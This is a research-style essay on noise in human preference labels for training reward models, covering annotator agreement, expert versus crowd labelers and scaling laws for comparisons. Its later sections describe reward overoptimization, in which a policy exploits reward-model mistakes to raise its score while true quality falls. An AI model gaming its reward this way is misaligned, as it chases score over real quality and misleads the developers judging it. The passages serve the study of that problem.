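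Some test sets need far more than three labels per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters a developer needs to compare models reliably. When the analysis accounted for each rater's behavior across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one measure on DICES, a dataset of chatbot safety ratings. On a toxicity dataset, it rose from 9 to 20. An unusually strict rater shifts the score of every item they label, so having the same few raters label more items doesn't average this out.

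### Where independence fails

Annotators' mistakes are not independent if some pairs are harder than others. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covers her worries about the bridal party but wrongly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. The other is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four workers chose the first and three chose the second. If annotators in general would split in the same proportions, a single label would favour the second summary 43% of the time, and a majority of three labels would favour it 39% of the time.

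Hard pairs also make the conversion underestimate the average noise rate. In the earlier example, with 2% noise on half the pairs and 38% on the rest, the average is 20%. Two annotators would agree on 74.5% of these pairs, which the formula converts to a noise rate of only 15%.

Shared biases are worse, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with each other. In the earlier example, a long summary with a false detail fools 70% of annotators on a tenth of the pairs, and 3% of labels on the other pairs are wrong. The true noise rate is about 10%, but the 91% agreement rate implies 5%. Taking the majority of three labels would raise the error rate on the misleading pairs from 70% to 78%. OpenAI's data show no consistent sign that majority voting amplifies a bias toward length. Majorities chose the longer summary more often than individual labelers did in two of the four sets above,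 and less often in the other two.

The agreement between different groups of judges can expose a failure of the assumption. If two judges have noise rates e₁ and e₂, independence implies that

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

On summaries from the small supervised model, labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time and with researchers 77.7% of the time. If each group had a single noise rate and errors were independent, these figures would imply that researchers were right 95% of the time and agreed with each other 91% of the time. Researchers actually agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, so no two noise rates fit all three results. The summary pairs that two researchers both judged may have been unusually hard.

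### Published noise rates

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected noise rates from earlier work and concluded that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy. They define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as expert preferences. In practice this reference varies, and Pan and colleagues used no human reference.

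| Collected by | Labels checked | Reference | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | People, on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench | Described as ground truth, such as expert preferences | 19–37% |
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | AI judges, on five datasets | Mostly human labels | 15–41% |
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | Reward models, on four datasets | Human labels in those datasets | 21–37% |
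| Pan and colleagues | Human and AI labels, in five datasets | Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels | 1.4–48% |

The highest noise rate for reward models, 36.8%, comes from Meta's model, which had 63.2% accuracy on Meta's own helpfulness labels. The rate therefore includes disagreements caused by near-ties and annotators' mistakes. The AI judge on OpenAI's Reddit summaries has a listed noise rate of 22%, but if the human labels used to check it had 17% noise, the judge was wrong about 8% of the time. Similarly, if the 19% to 37% range for people is how often two equally noisy annotators disagreed, each had a noise rate of 11% to 24%.

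The measured rate of disagreement can depend more on what the labels are compared against than on the dataset. On HH-RLHF, AI judges disagreed with about 30% of the human labels, while Cleanlab flagged 39%. Cleanlab flagged only 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset with human ratings. In its successor, HelpSteer2, annotators had opposing preferences on 24% of pairs. The two datasets are not identical, but a low flag rate doesn't mean that people agree.

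Published agreement rates can also be too high when developers leave out pairs with high disagreement. The public release of HelpSteer2 excludes such pairs, so Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations, including those for the excluded pairs.

### How much disagreement is error

Zhang and colleagues argue that most minority choices are not mistakes, although calculating the noise rate from agreement treats them all as mistakes. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had strong preferences in both directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

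The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting was a factor in 20% and 32%, and an unclear prompt in 20% and 22%. In one example of an unclear prompt, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described how robust and scalable it was, and the other displayed a command prompt. The researchers attribute more than 75% of disagreements at least partly to taste or unclear prompts.

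That figure is weaker evidence against annotator error than it appears. Their "errors" category, at 14% and 24%, covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. It does not separately count cases where an annotator clicked the wrong button. Two long answers nearly always differ in length or formatting, so a reader can usually attribute an accidental disagreement to one of those differences.

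A better argument is that disagreement is partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Given one pair of responses that strongly divided annotators and one that did not, the model identified the divisive pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, where chance is 50%. Standard reward models did slightly worse than chance. Random slips would not be predictable from the text, so at least some of the disagreement has another cause. The new model also predicted preferences as accurately as the standard ones.

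Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each response as acceptable or not, instead of choosing between responses. Their opening example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so the researchers conclude that picking one winner discards valid answers.

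However, participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each participant had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The number of such prompts therefore can't distinguish real cultural differences from chance, and the participants' written reasons are better evidence. It does show that forced choices will often be between two responses that most people would accept, and labels on such pairs may be poor evidence of quality.

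Comparing one person's repeated ratings rules out disagreement caused by differences in values between people. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same annotator gave to near-identical items on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, and 36% in PluriHarms, which covers harmful prompts. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

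Less consistent annotators in PluriHarms gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistencies didn't cancel out. Removing these annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings could come partly from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to judge the same pairs twice. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one of which drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. By the agreement formula, 68% implies a noise rate of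 20%, even without differences in values between annotators. Some of the other 32% may not be reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time.

With both kinds of repeat, a developer could separate stable differences between people from inconsistency within each person. If w is how often one person repeats a choice, b is how often two people agree, and s is how often their stable preferences agree, then with independent slips

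2b − 1 = (2w − 1)(2s − 1)

For example, if people repeat their own choices 80% of the time and agree with others 72% of the time, their stable preferences agree on 87% of pairs. Both rates must come from the same pairs, so the 68% for personal ChatGPT questions can't be combined with OpenAI's 72% for summaries. A shared calibration pool could provide both rates.

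## Expert labels compared with crowd labels

Annotators may agree because they share the developer's standard or because they share a habit the developer would reject. Better-qualified or better-trained annotators could make fewer random errors, or they could catch errors that ordinary annotators tend to miss together. Reducing random errors has limited value, because if ordinary labels have 17% noise, even a perfect label is worth only 2.3 of them under the (1 − 2e)² rule. But adding ordinary labels doesn't correct a shared mistake, however many are added, so a label from an expert who avoids the mistake can be worth far more. Most studies of experts measure only how often experts agree with other people, and few train separate models on expert and ordinary labels.

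### Labelers who preferred copied sentences

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues hired labelers through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, to pick the best of four texts. In one task, the labelers picked the happiest continuation of a book excerpt, and in another, the best summary of a Reddit post. Two of the authors then answered 100 of the same questions for each task.

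| Who is compared | Agreement on continuations | Agreement on Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two hired labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

If authors and labelers had the same standard and differed only in how often they made mistakes, the agreement rates within each group would predict the rate between the groups. The predicted rate is 47% for continuations, close to the observed 44%, and 52% for summaries, well above the observed 38%. The labelers were probably just noisier than the authors at judging happy prose, but they seem to have judged summaries by a different standard.

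The labelers' standard apparently favored copying. After training on 60,000 labels, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the policy's summaries for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

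Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the labelers' preference for copying. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying policy accurate, against 8 of 30 from a supervised model that paraphrased. Labelers may also have looked for copied sentences because this is a quick way to check a summary. The reward model learns to reward copying whether labelers were following the instructions or taking a shortcut.

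Scale's quality control was unlikely to catch this because it tested freelancers on questions where several trusted labelers had agreed, so a habit those labelers shared would have passed the test. The labels also arrived while the policy was training, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after the run had finished.

### Training labelers to agree with researchers

Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team at OpenAI, tried to fix the mismatch. They compared many summaries themselves before writing the instructions. New labelers went through paid training, where they could see which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post. The researchers also ran a chat room and office hours, held occasional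 video calls about disagreements, and fired the weakest performers.

With this training, Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on summaries from a small supervised model, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so discussion could settle many of the remaining disagreements.

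Several things besides labeler training changed as agreement between labelers and researchers rose from 38% to 77%. The later labelers chose between two summaries instead of four, so guessing would have given 50% agreement instead of 25%. The team also switched to larger models, filtered the posts, hired from more sources and collected labels in batches. To adjust roughly for guessing, we can rescale agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 100. Researchers' agreement with each other is then 48 in the first study and 46 in the second, while their agreement with labelers rises from 17 to 54. The later labelers probably did agree more with the researchers, but these figures can't separate the effect of training from that of hiring different people.

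Both studies also tested copying a text's first three sentences as its summary. On Reddit posts, the earlier labelers preferred this to the human-written summary 97% of the time, whereas it did badly with the later labelers. On news articles, the later labelers still preferred the copied sentences, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked by hand. The earlier labelers' preference for copying may therefore have been reasonable for news, where the opening usually has the main facts.

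Neither team trained separate reward models on expert and crowd labels of the same summaries, so the improvement in the policy between the two studies doesn't measure how much the better labels helped.

### Choosing crowdworkers by their writing

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its responses. They looked at the 20 or so workers who had produced about 80% of the early data, and kept those whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied. They did not filter workers by their agreement with Anthropic's researchers, which averaged only about 63%.

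They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as worthwhile as a smaller dataset with more checking, but they ran no experiment to test this. Their impression that workers from the general and international pools produced worse data also came from spot checks, not a systematic study. So few people supplied most of the labels that much of the variety must have come from the conversations rather than the number of judges.

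The 63% may also be a little low, because it came from about 320 comparisons on which the reward model was several points less accurate than on the full test set. On the same comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained only on crowdworkers' labels. One would expect this if many of the crowdworkers' errors were random, because a reward model averages over them.

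Some errors were not random. Workers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, which anyone could have discovered by clicking. On a separate test, the reward model's most confident mistakes were to prefer a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case it favored an explanation of US presidential elections with subtle factual errors. (Researchers wrote that answer by hand, so its unfamiliar style may have contributed.)

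Crowdworkers preferred the responses of Anthropic's final policy to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Crowdworkers also supplied the training labels, so this comparison can't detect mistakes that crowdworkers overlook.

### What an expert can see

In the earlier example, a tenth of the pairs included a long summary with a false detail, and 70% of annotators chose that summary. Suppose a specialist would choose the accurate summary 90% of the time. If specialists provide a share s of the labels on these pairs, the accurate summary is chosen with probability 0.3 + 0.6s, which exceeds 50% when s is above one third. To correct the reward model's ordering, specialists need to provide only about 3% of all the labels if the developer can identify these pairs in advance, but a third if not.

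On the other pairs, ordinary annotators were wrong 3% of the time, so even a perfect label would be worth only 1.13 of theirs. Expertise should therefore matter most when a response has an error that a layperson can't see, such as an unsafe drug dose, a bug in a program or a misreading of a statute. It should matter little for a summary of a short Reddit post, which any reader can check against the post, and it can't help with a near-tie, where there is no error to find.

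Time and tools may be a substitute for qualifications, as the gains from Liu and colleagues' rules and search engines suggest.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

The cleanest test would be to have both groups label the same pairs, then train one reward model on each group's labels. The MultiPref dataset, which *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) used, makes this possible. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs, each labeled by two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

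*ResponseRank* trained on one of the four labels, drawn at random, and tested on the majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained on the majority vote or on all the labels. Both designs mix expert and crowd labels, so we can't tell from their results whether the experts' labels were better for training.

Even a direct comparison might show little difference between expert and crowd labels. Suppose the experts had 15% noise and the crowdworkers 20%, with no shared mistakes in either group. The expert labels would carry 1.36 times as much information, or 0.44 of a doubling, which would add about 0.5 points of accuracy at OpenAI's rate for summaries. *ResponseRank* holds out 2,000 pairs for testing and ignores ties, which make up about a quarter of all labels, so roughly 1,500 pairs remain. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is then about 1.2 points. The experts' advantage would be hard to see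 on a test set of this size if it came only from fewer random errors.

### Nvidia's vetted and specialist annotators

Nvidia built a series of small datasets with increasingly careful annotation. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used about 1,000 vetted but non-specialist annotators in the United States. At least three people rated each response, and at least two human reviewers checked every rating. Clearer guidelines, reviews and the removal of unreliable annotators raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that increase was automatic, because the team kept only the three ratings that agreed most. In total, they discarded about half of all ratings.

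They trained the same 70-billion-parameter base model on this dataset and three older ones, and tested each reward model on RewardBench:

| Training data | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant (volunteers) | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 79.1% |
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 73.9% |
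| HelpSteer (one rating per response) | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 66.1% |

HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs, less than a tenth as many as HH-RLHF, but the reward model trained on it scored 15 points higher on average. The whole advantage came from the harder sections. On ordinary chat, the HelpSteer2 model scored 3 points lower than the one trained on HH-RLHF's crowdworker labels. This fits the idea that careful labels matter most where mistakes are hard to see. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, and its responses came from stronger models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better labels from that of better responses.

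Training with the HelpSteer2 reward model raised a policy's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations judged by GPT-4, from 7.96 to as much as 8.28. Nvidia's team did not train policies with reward models from the other three datasets, so this gain cannot be compared across datasets.

The team had removed prompts containing code because their annotators lacked the expertise to judge them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, brought in specialists. Annotators of science and mathematics prompts needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed work experience in software engineering. Separate reward models trained on each set, again from one 70-billion-parameter model, gave mixed results:

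| Annotators | Pairs collected | RM-Bench: mathematics | RM-Bench: code | JudgeBench: coding | RM-Bench: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 79.8% | 63.1% | 59.5% | 77.1% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 79.9% | 68.5% | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| Software engineering | 8,857 | 71.4% | 65.5% | 54.8% | 73.5% |

Labels from people with science degrees matched or beat the general annotators' labels on these tests with about a quarter as many pairs. The software engineers' labels gave the worst result on JudgeBench's coding questions. Those scores are all multiples of 1/42, so the test probably has 42 questions, and the engineers' labels did worse than the general annotators' by only two questions. Still, one would expect engineers' labels to be clearly better on code.

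Wang and colleagues suggest that their instructions to the engineers explain the result. They asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but both tests pick the winner by correctness alone. The engineers may have been good judges of code for a real project and still produced labels that trained a reward model to be poor at spotting bugs in competition-style solutions.

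The policies are better evidence of what the specialists added. Nvidia's team trained one policy with a reward model based on all three sets in the table, and another with an earlier reward model based on HelpSteer2. On WildBench, a test of real user requests, the policy with specialist labels scored 62.0 on coding and the other scored 57.6. Their scores in the remaining four categories differed by at most 1.4 points. But HelpSteer2 had left out code, so the coding gain could come from having any code labels, whoever wrote them. For a developer who would otherwise drop coding prompts, the main benefit of hiring specialists may be that they can label them.

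AI judges can also supply the labels. The HelpSteer2 paper lists RewardBench results for five reward models trained on data that GPT-4 generated. On ordinary chat they scored 93% to 98%, above the HelpSteer2 model's 91%, but on harder chat they scored 47% to 77%, below the HelpSteer2 model's 80%. The best of the five averaged 90.8%, above both the HelpSteer2 model (88.8%) and the best GPT-4 version used directly as a judge (85.9%). A reward model can therefore do better than the judge that labeled its data, just as Anthropic's agreed with researchers more often than its crowdworkers did. However, the models differ in size and training method, and GPT-4 also chose the winners for some of the harder chat questions, which favors reward models trained on its judgements. On RM-Bench, with the same base model throughout, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2's human preferences scored 77.3%, and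 models trained on two collections that mix human and AI labels scored 76.3% and 73.6%.

### Correct labels in medicine

A controlled experiment in medicine tested the accuracy of specialist labels, but not who should provide them. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, examined a benchmark for calculating medical risk scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 had extracted the facts for the original answers, and scripts had done the arithmetic. At least 27% of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. One script counted part of a coma score twice, a consistent error that more data of the same kind would reinforce.

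The researchers had a newer AI model recalculate the answers five times and mostly kept those on which at least four runs agreed. They then trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 4,593 cases, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. They kept everything else the same.

Both copies started at 28% accuracy on 50 test cases that physicians had worked out themselves. Training on the original answers raised this to 38.4%, and training on the new answers raised it to 51.9%, a difference of 13.5 points, or about seven cases. Ye and colleagues give a 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points, which is too narrow to include the uncertainty from testing on only 50 cases. They had also picked cases where the two sets of answers disagreed most. On 887 cases scored against the new answers, the gap was 8.7 points.

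The training labels were numerical answers rather than preferences. An AI model produced the better set of labels, and physicians mainly checked whether it was better. The result shows how much a policy can gain from correct labels in a field where spotting errors takes expertise, but a developer may not need a specialist to write each label.

*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) similarly used two experts to check 200 preference labels in counseling. One agreed with 184 of the labels and the other with 170. Reward models trained on the full dataset clearly beat general-purpose ones on the dataset's own test set, but they had the advantage of training on labels from the same source.

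### Expert taste

On questions of taste, an expert's label may be no more accurate than a layperson's, because the two judge by different standards. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers trained in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. When an AI model wrote from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred human prose, while the general readers rated the AI's prose higher in quality. The trained readers also agreed with each other much more, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.08 for the general readers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

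*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar split. Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons, 38.7 percentage points more than general readers did. After the researchers fine-tuned the AI model on an author's books, both groups preferred its writing, and the gap shrank to 6.7 points. The value of an expert's label can therefore change as the policy improves, even when the experts and the task stay the same.

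Neither study trained a reward model on the two groups' choices. A model fitted to the trained readers' labels would probably predict trained readers' choices better, and everyone else's worse, than one fitted to the other group's labels. In that case, a developer whose users are mostly general readers would pay more for labels that lead the policy away from what those users like.

A developer who wants professional taste probably can't get it from general preference data. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) found that leading reward models were close to chance at judging writing quality. Reward models trained on expert edits agreed with experts 66% of the time, and 72% when the two scores were more than a point apart.

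Experts also differ from one another. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) tried to make language models reproduce nine experts' judgements of written proposals, and the difficulty varied substantially between experts. Giving the model an expert's stated criteria and reasoning did not consistently help. The models matched experts more easily on questions about a proposal's content than on questions that depended on outside knowledge or values. If a developer hires a single expert to define good work, the policy may learn that person's preferences along with the profession's standards.

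## How the number of comparisons limits the policy's gain

Overoptimization limits how much a policy can gain from its reward model. The number of comparisons affects when overoptimization begins, because a reward model trained on fewer comparisons makes more mistakes that the policy can exploit.

### How optimization selects for mistakes

Gao and colleagues print an example from their best-of-N experiments. The prompt is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Choosing among 10 answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge". Choosing among 100, it picked a muddled answer about a tornado. Its own score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. (With 30,000 answers it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, and the gold model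 isn't much of a judge of riddles either.)

An answer can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the share of the gain in score that is real is then

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

If true reward and the reward model's error have equal variance, half of the gain in the model's score is a gain in true reward. Choosing the answer with the highest true reward out of 16 would gain 1.77 standard deviations of true reward on average, but choosing the one with the highest score from this reward model would gain only 1.25. If doubling the number of comparisons halved the error variance, the gain would rise to 1.44, and another doubling would raise it to 1.58.

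With errors of this kind, more optimization never makes the policy worse, but it improves the policy less than the score indicates. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed declines in policy quality mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, such as very long answers.

### Gao and colleagues' formulas

In their gold-model experiments, the researchers measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold reward, R:

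best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the true reward rise faster at first, and a larger β makes overoptimization set in sooner. With best-of-N, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles the highest reward the policy can reach. It also quadruples the KL divergence at the peak, which would raise an optimal sample count of 16, for example, to about 4,200. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

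Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and found that it still fitted well at up to 60,000. With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, α and β for best-of-N changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the peak. When they varied the number of comparisons, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β followed no clean trend, so they could not predict the peak in the same way.

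Gao and colleagues found a rough minimum of about 2,000 comparisons. Below it, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and optimizing against them improved the policy little. Above it, all the reward models improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not reach the minimum with much less data, although Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of their other internal results.

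A small dataset also means few training updates, which could have explained the threshold. To test this, the researchers trained some reward models on 2,000 comparisons for four passes instead of one. The loss on held-out comparisons was 0.684, against 0.686 after one pass and 0.693 for guessing, and the gold reward did not change. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same number of updates as the four-pass runs, lowered the loss to 0.655 and substantially improved the gold reward, so the improvement came from the new labels. In the experiments with human labels, more data also came with more updates, but this result makes that less of a concern.

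Gao and colleagues also asked whether two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, even if one is large and trained on little data and the other is small and trained on a lot. If so, a developer could estimate the limit on the policy's gain from the loss, and could compare the accuracy gained by doubling the data with that gained by doubling the model size to decide which to increase. They plotted held-out loss against the gold reward from best-of-1,000 and found only weak evidence for the idea.

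### A law for the number of comparisons

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies the missing law. The policy's gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit.

The law comes from a simplified model of preference data. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing any of the rewards. The gain is the average true reward of the trained policy's responses minus μ, and it satisfies

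gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof derives one limit from the number of comparisons and another from the KL budget.

The first limit arises because M comparisons include at most 2M different responses. In this model, the labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The most the policy can do is pick the best compared response that suits the prompt, or an average response if none of those is above average. Z denotes the gain from this ideal choice.

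Z is therefore the largest number in a list that contains 0 and the values of R − μ for the suitable compared responses, of which there are at most 2pM on average. For any positive number t, exp(tZ) is one of the terms in the sum of exp(t × value) over the list, so it can't exceed that sum. The average of exp(t(R − μ)) for a normally distributed reward R is exp(t²σ²/2), which gives

average of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2)

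The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, so exp(t × average Z) obeys the same limit. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The second limit starts from the fact that the starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the average reward of its responses is μ. Training shifts probability towards better responses, but only as far as the KL budget allows. A standard inequality says how much this can achieve. If one distribution is within a KL divergence of K of another, the average of any quantity f under the first is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the second. Setting f = t(R − μ) gives

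t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives the same expression as before with K in place of log(1 + 2pM), so the gain is at most σ√(2K). Both limits always apply, so the gain is at most the smaller of the two.

The bound holds however the reward model is trained and whether or not the labels are noisy. The paper also proves that a well-chosen dataset can come within a factor of about √2 of the bound when M and K are large. This dataset compares every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which ranks the whole set.

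The KL budget should therefore grow with log M. The KL divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many samples. In the theory, exceeding this budget neither improves nor harms the policy, because the theoretical reward model makes perfect use of its data. Gao and colleagues' reward models were imperfect, and their policies got worse when optimized too far.

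### Testing the law

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the gain in gold reward at the best value of N. (They found that value with the gold model, which a developer working with people's labels couldn't do.)

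With noiseless labels, a linear fit in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain for all three sizes of proxy. For the smallest proxy, R² was 0.992 for a linear fit in √log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M, and 0.571 for M. For the two larger proxies, a statistical test favored √log M over log M.

In a second version, the labels were drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless ones. The formula still fitted, with R² between 0.95 and 0.96, but log M fitted equally well for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy. The label errors fall mostly on near-ties, so the result may not hold for a dataset in which a random third of the labels are wrong.

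The log M and √log M curves are hard to tell apart with data like these. If they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total gain. They also have similar implications for how many comparisons a developer should buy next. Under a log M law, each tenfold increase in comparisons would add the same gain. Under the √log M law, the added gain shrinks slowly, because √ln M rises by 0.42 from 600 to 6,000 comparisons, by 0.37 from 6,000 to 60,000, and by 0.33 from 60,000 to 600,000. A developer with 60,000 comparisons who wanted to repeat the gain from the first of these steps would need about 1.16 million in total, or 19 times as many.

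The close fit is better evidence for the formula than for the theory behind it. The theory assumes that a label on one response gives no information about the quality of any other. Each training response in the experiment appeared in just one pair, so if the theory's assumptions held, a response that had won its only comparison would be 0.56σ better than average, and no policy could gain more than this, however many pairs the dataset contained. The gain rose with M because the reward models generalized to new responses, which the theory represents only loosely, through p. The fit also has two free constants, so it tests the shape of the curve but not the predicted size of the gain.

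The number of training updates could also affect the shape. The proxies trained in batches of 600 comparisons, so the one with the smallest dataset received a single update and the one with the largest received 500. There is also no sign of Gao and colleagues' threshold, although about a fifth of the fitted range of √log M lies below 2,000 comparisons. Perhaps newer language models need fewer labels before they start to work as reward models.

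The experiment used no human labels and trained no policy. Besides best-of-N, it tested only an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights a fixed set of responses. Gao and colleagues found that real reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL budget calculated for one would not suit the other. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards. On all four prompts the researchers checked, the reward distribution had a longer lower tail than upper tail, which probably leaves less to gain from searching through many responses for the best one.

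### Signs of the limit in trained policies

Developers who have only human labels can't measure the true reward, so Bai and colleagues used a second reward model as a partial substitute. They split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's responses with both. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 of its own responses. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit mistakes specific to that model. Larger reward models were harder to exploit than smaller ones.

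The gap reflects errors that depend on which comparisons went into each half, and more data should reduce those errors. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect mistakes both reward models share. The test also trains each reward model on only half the comparisons, so one trained on all of them could presumably support more policy training than the test suggests.

Hou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave a policy more training without changing its reward model. They collected over 200,000 prompts and tracked the policy's results on tests in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The reward model's score rose steadily throughout, but the test results rose quickly at first and then barely moved.

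Sampling more responses to each prompt also helped only a little. The starting policy averaged 50.7 across five tests. Training with a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 52.3 with four responses per prompt and 53.0 with 16. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the averages were 53.5 and 53.6, so switching to the larger reward model helped more than quadrupling the responses. Hou and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward model may stop the policy from improving further, though they also consider the training method a possible cause.

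The additional prompts in this experiment had no preference labels and were used only to train the policy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that more preference data does little for a policy, although other researchers have cited it as evidence of that. More data for the reward model did help in the mathematics experiment.

### Policies trained on different numbers of human labels

Ziegler and colleagues are among the few to have trained policies on different numbers of human labels. Each label picks the best of four texts, so it carries more information than an ordinary comparison. When the task was to continue a story in a happy or a descriptive style, a policy trained on 5,000 labels did nearly as well as one trained on 20,000, winning 48% and 47% of their direct contests.

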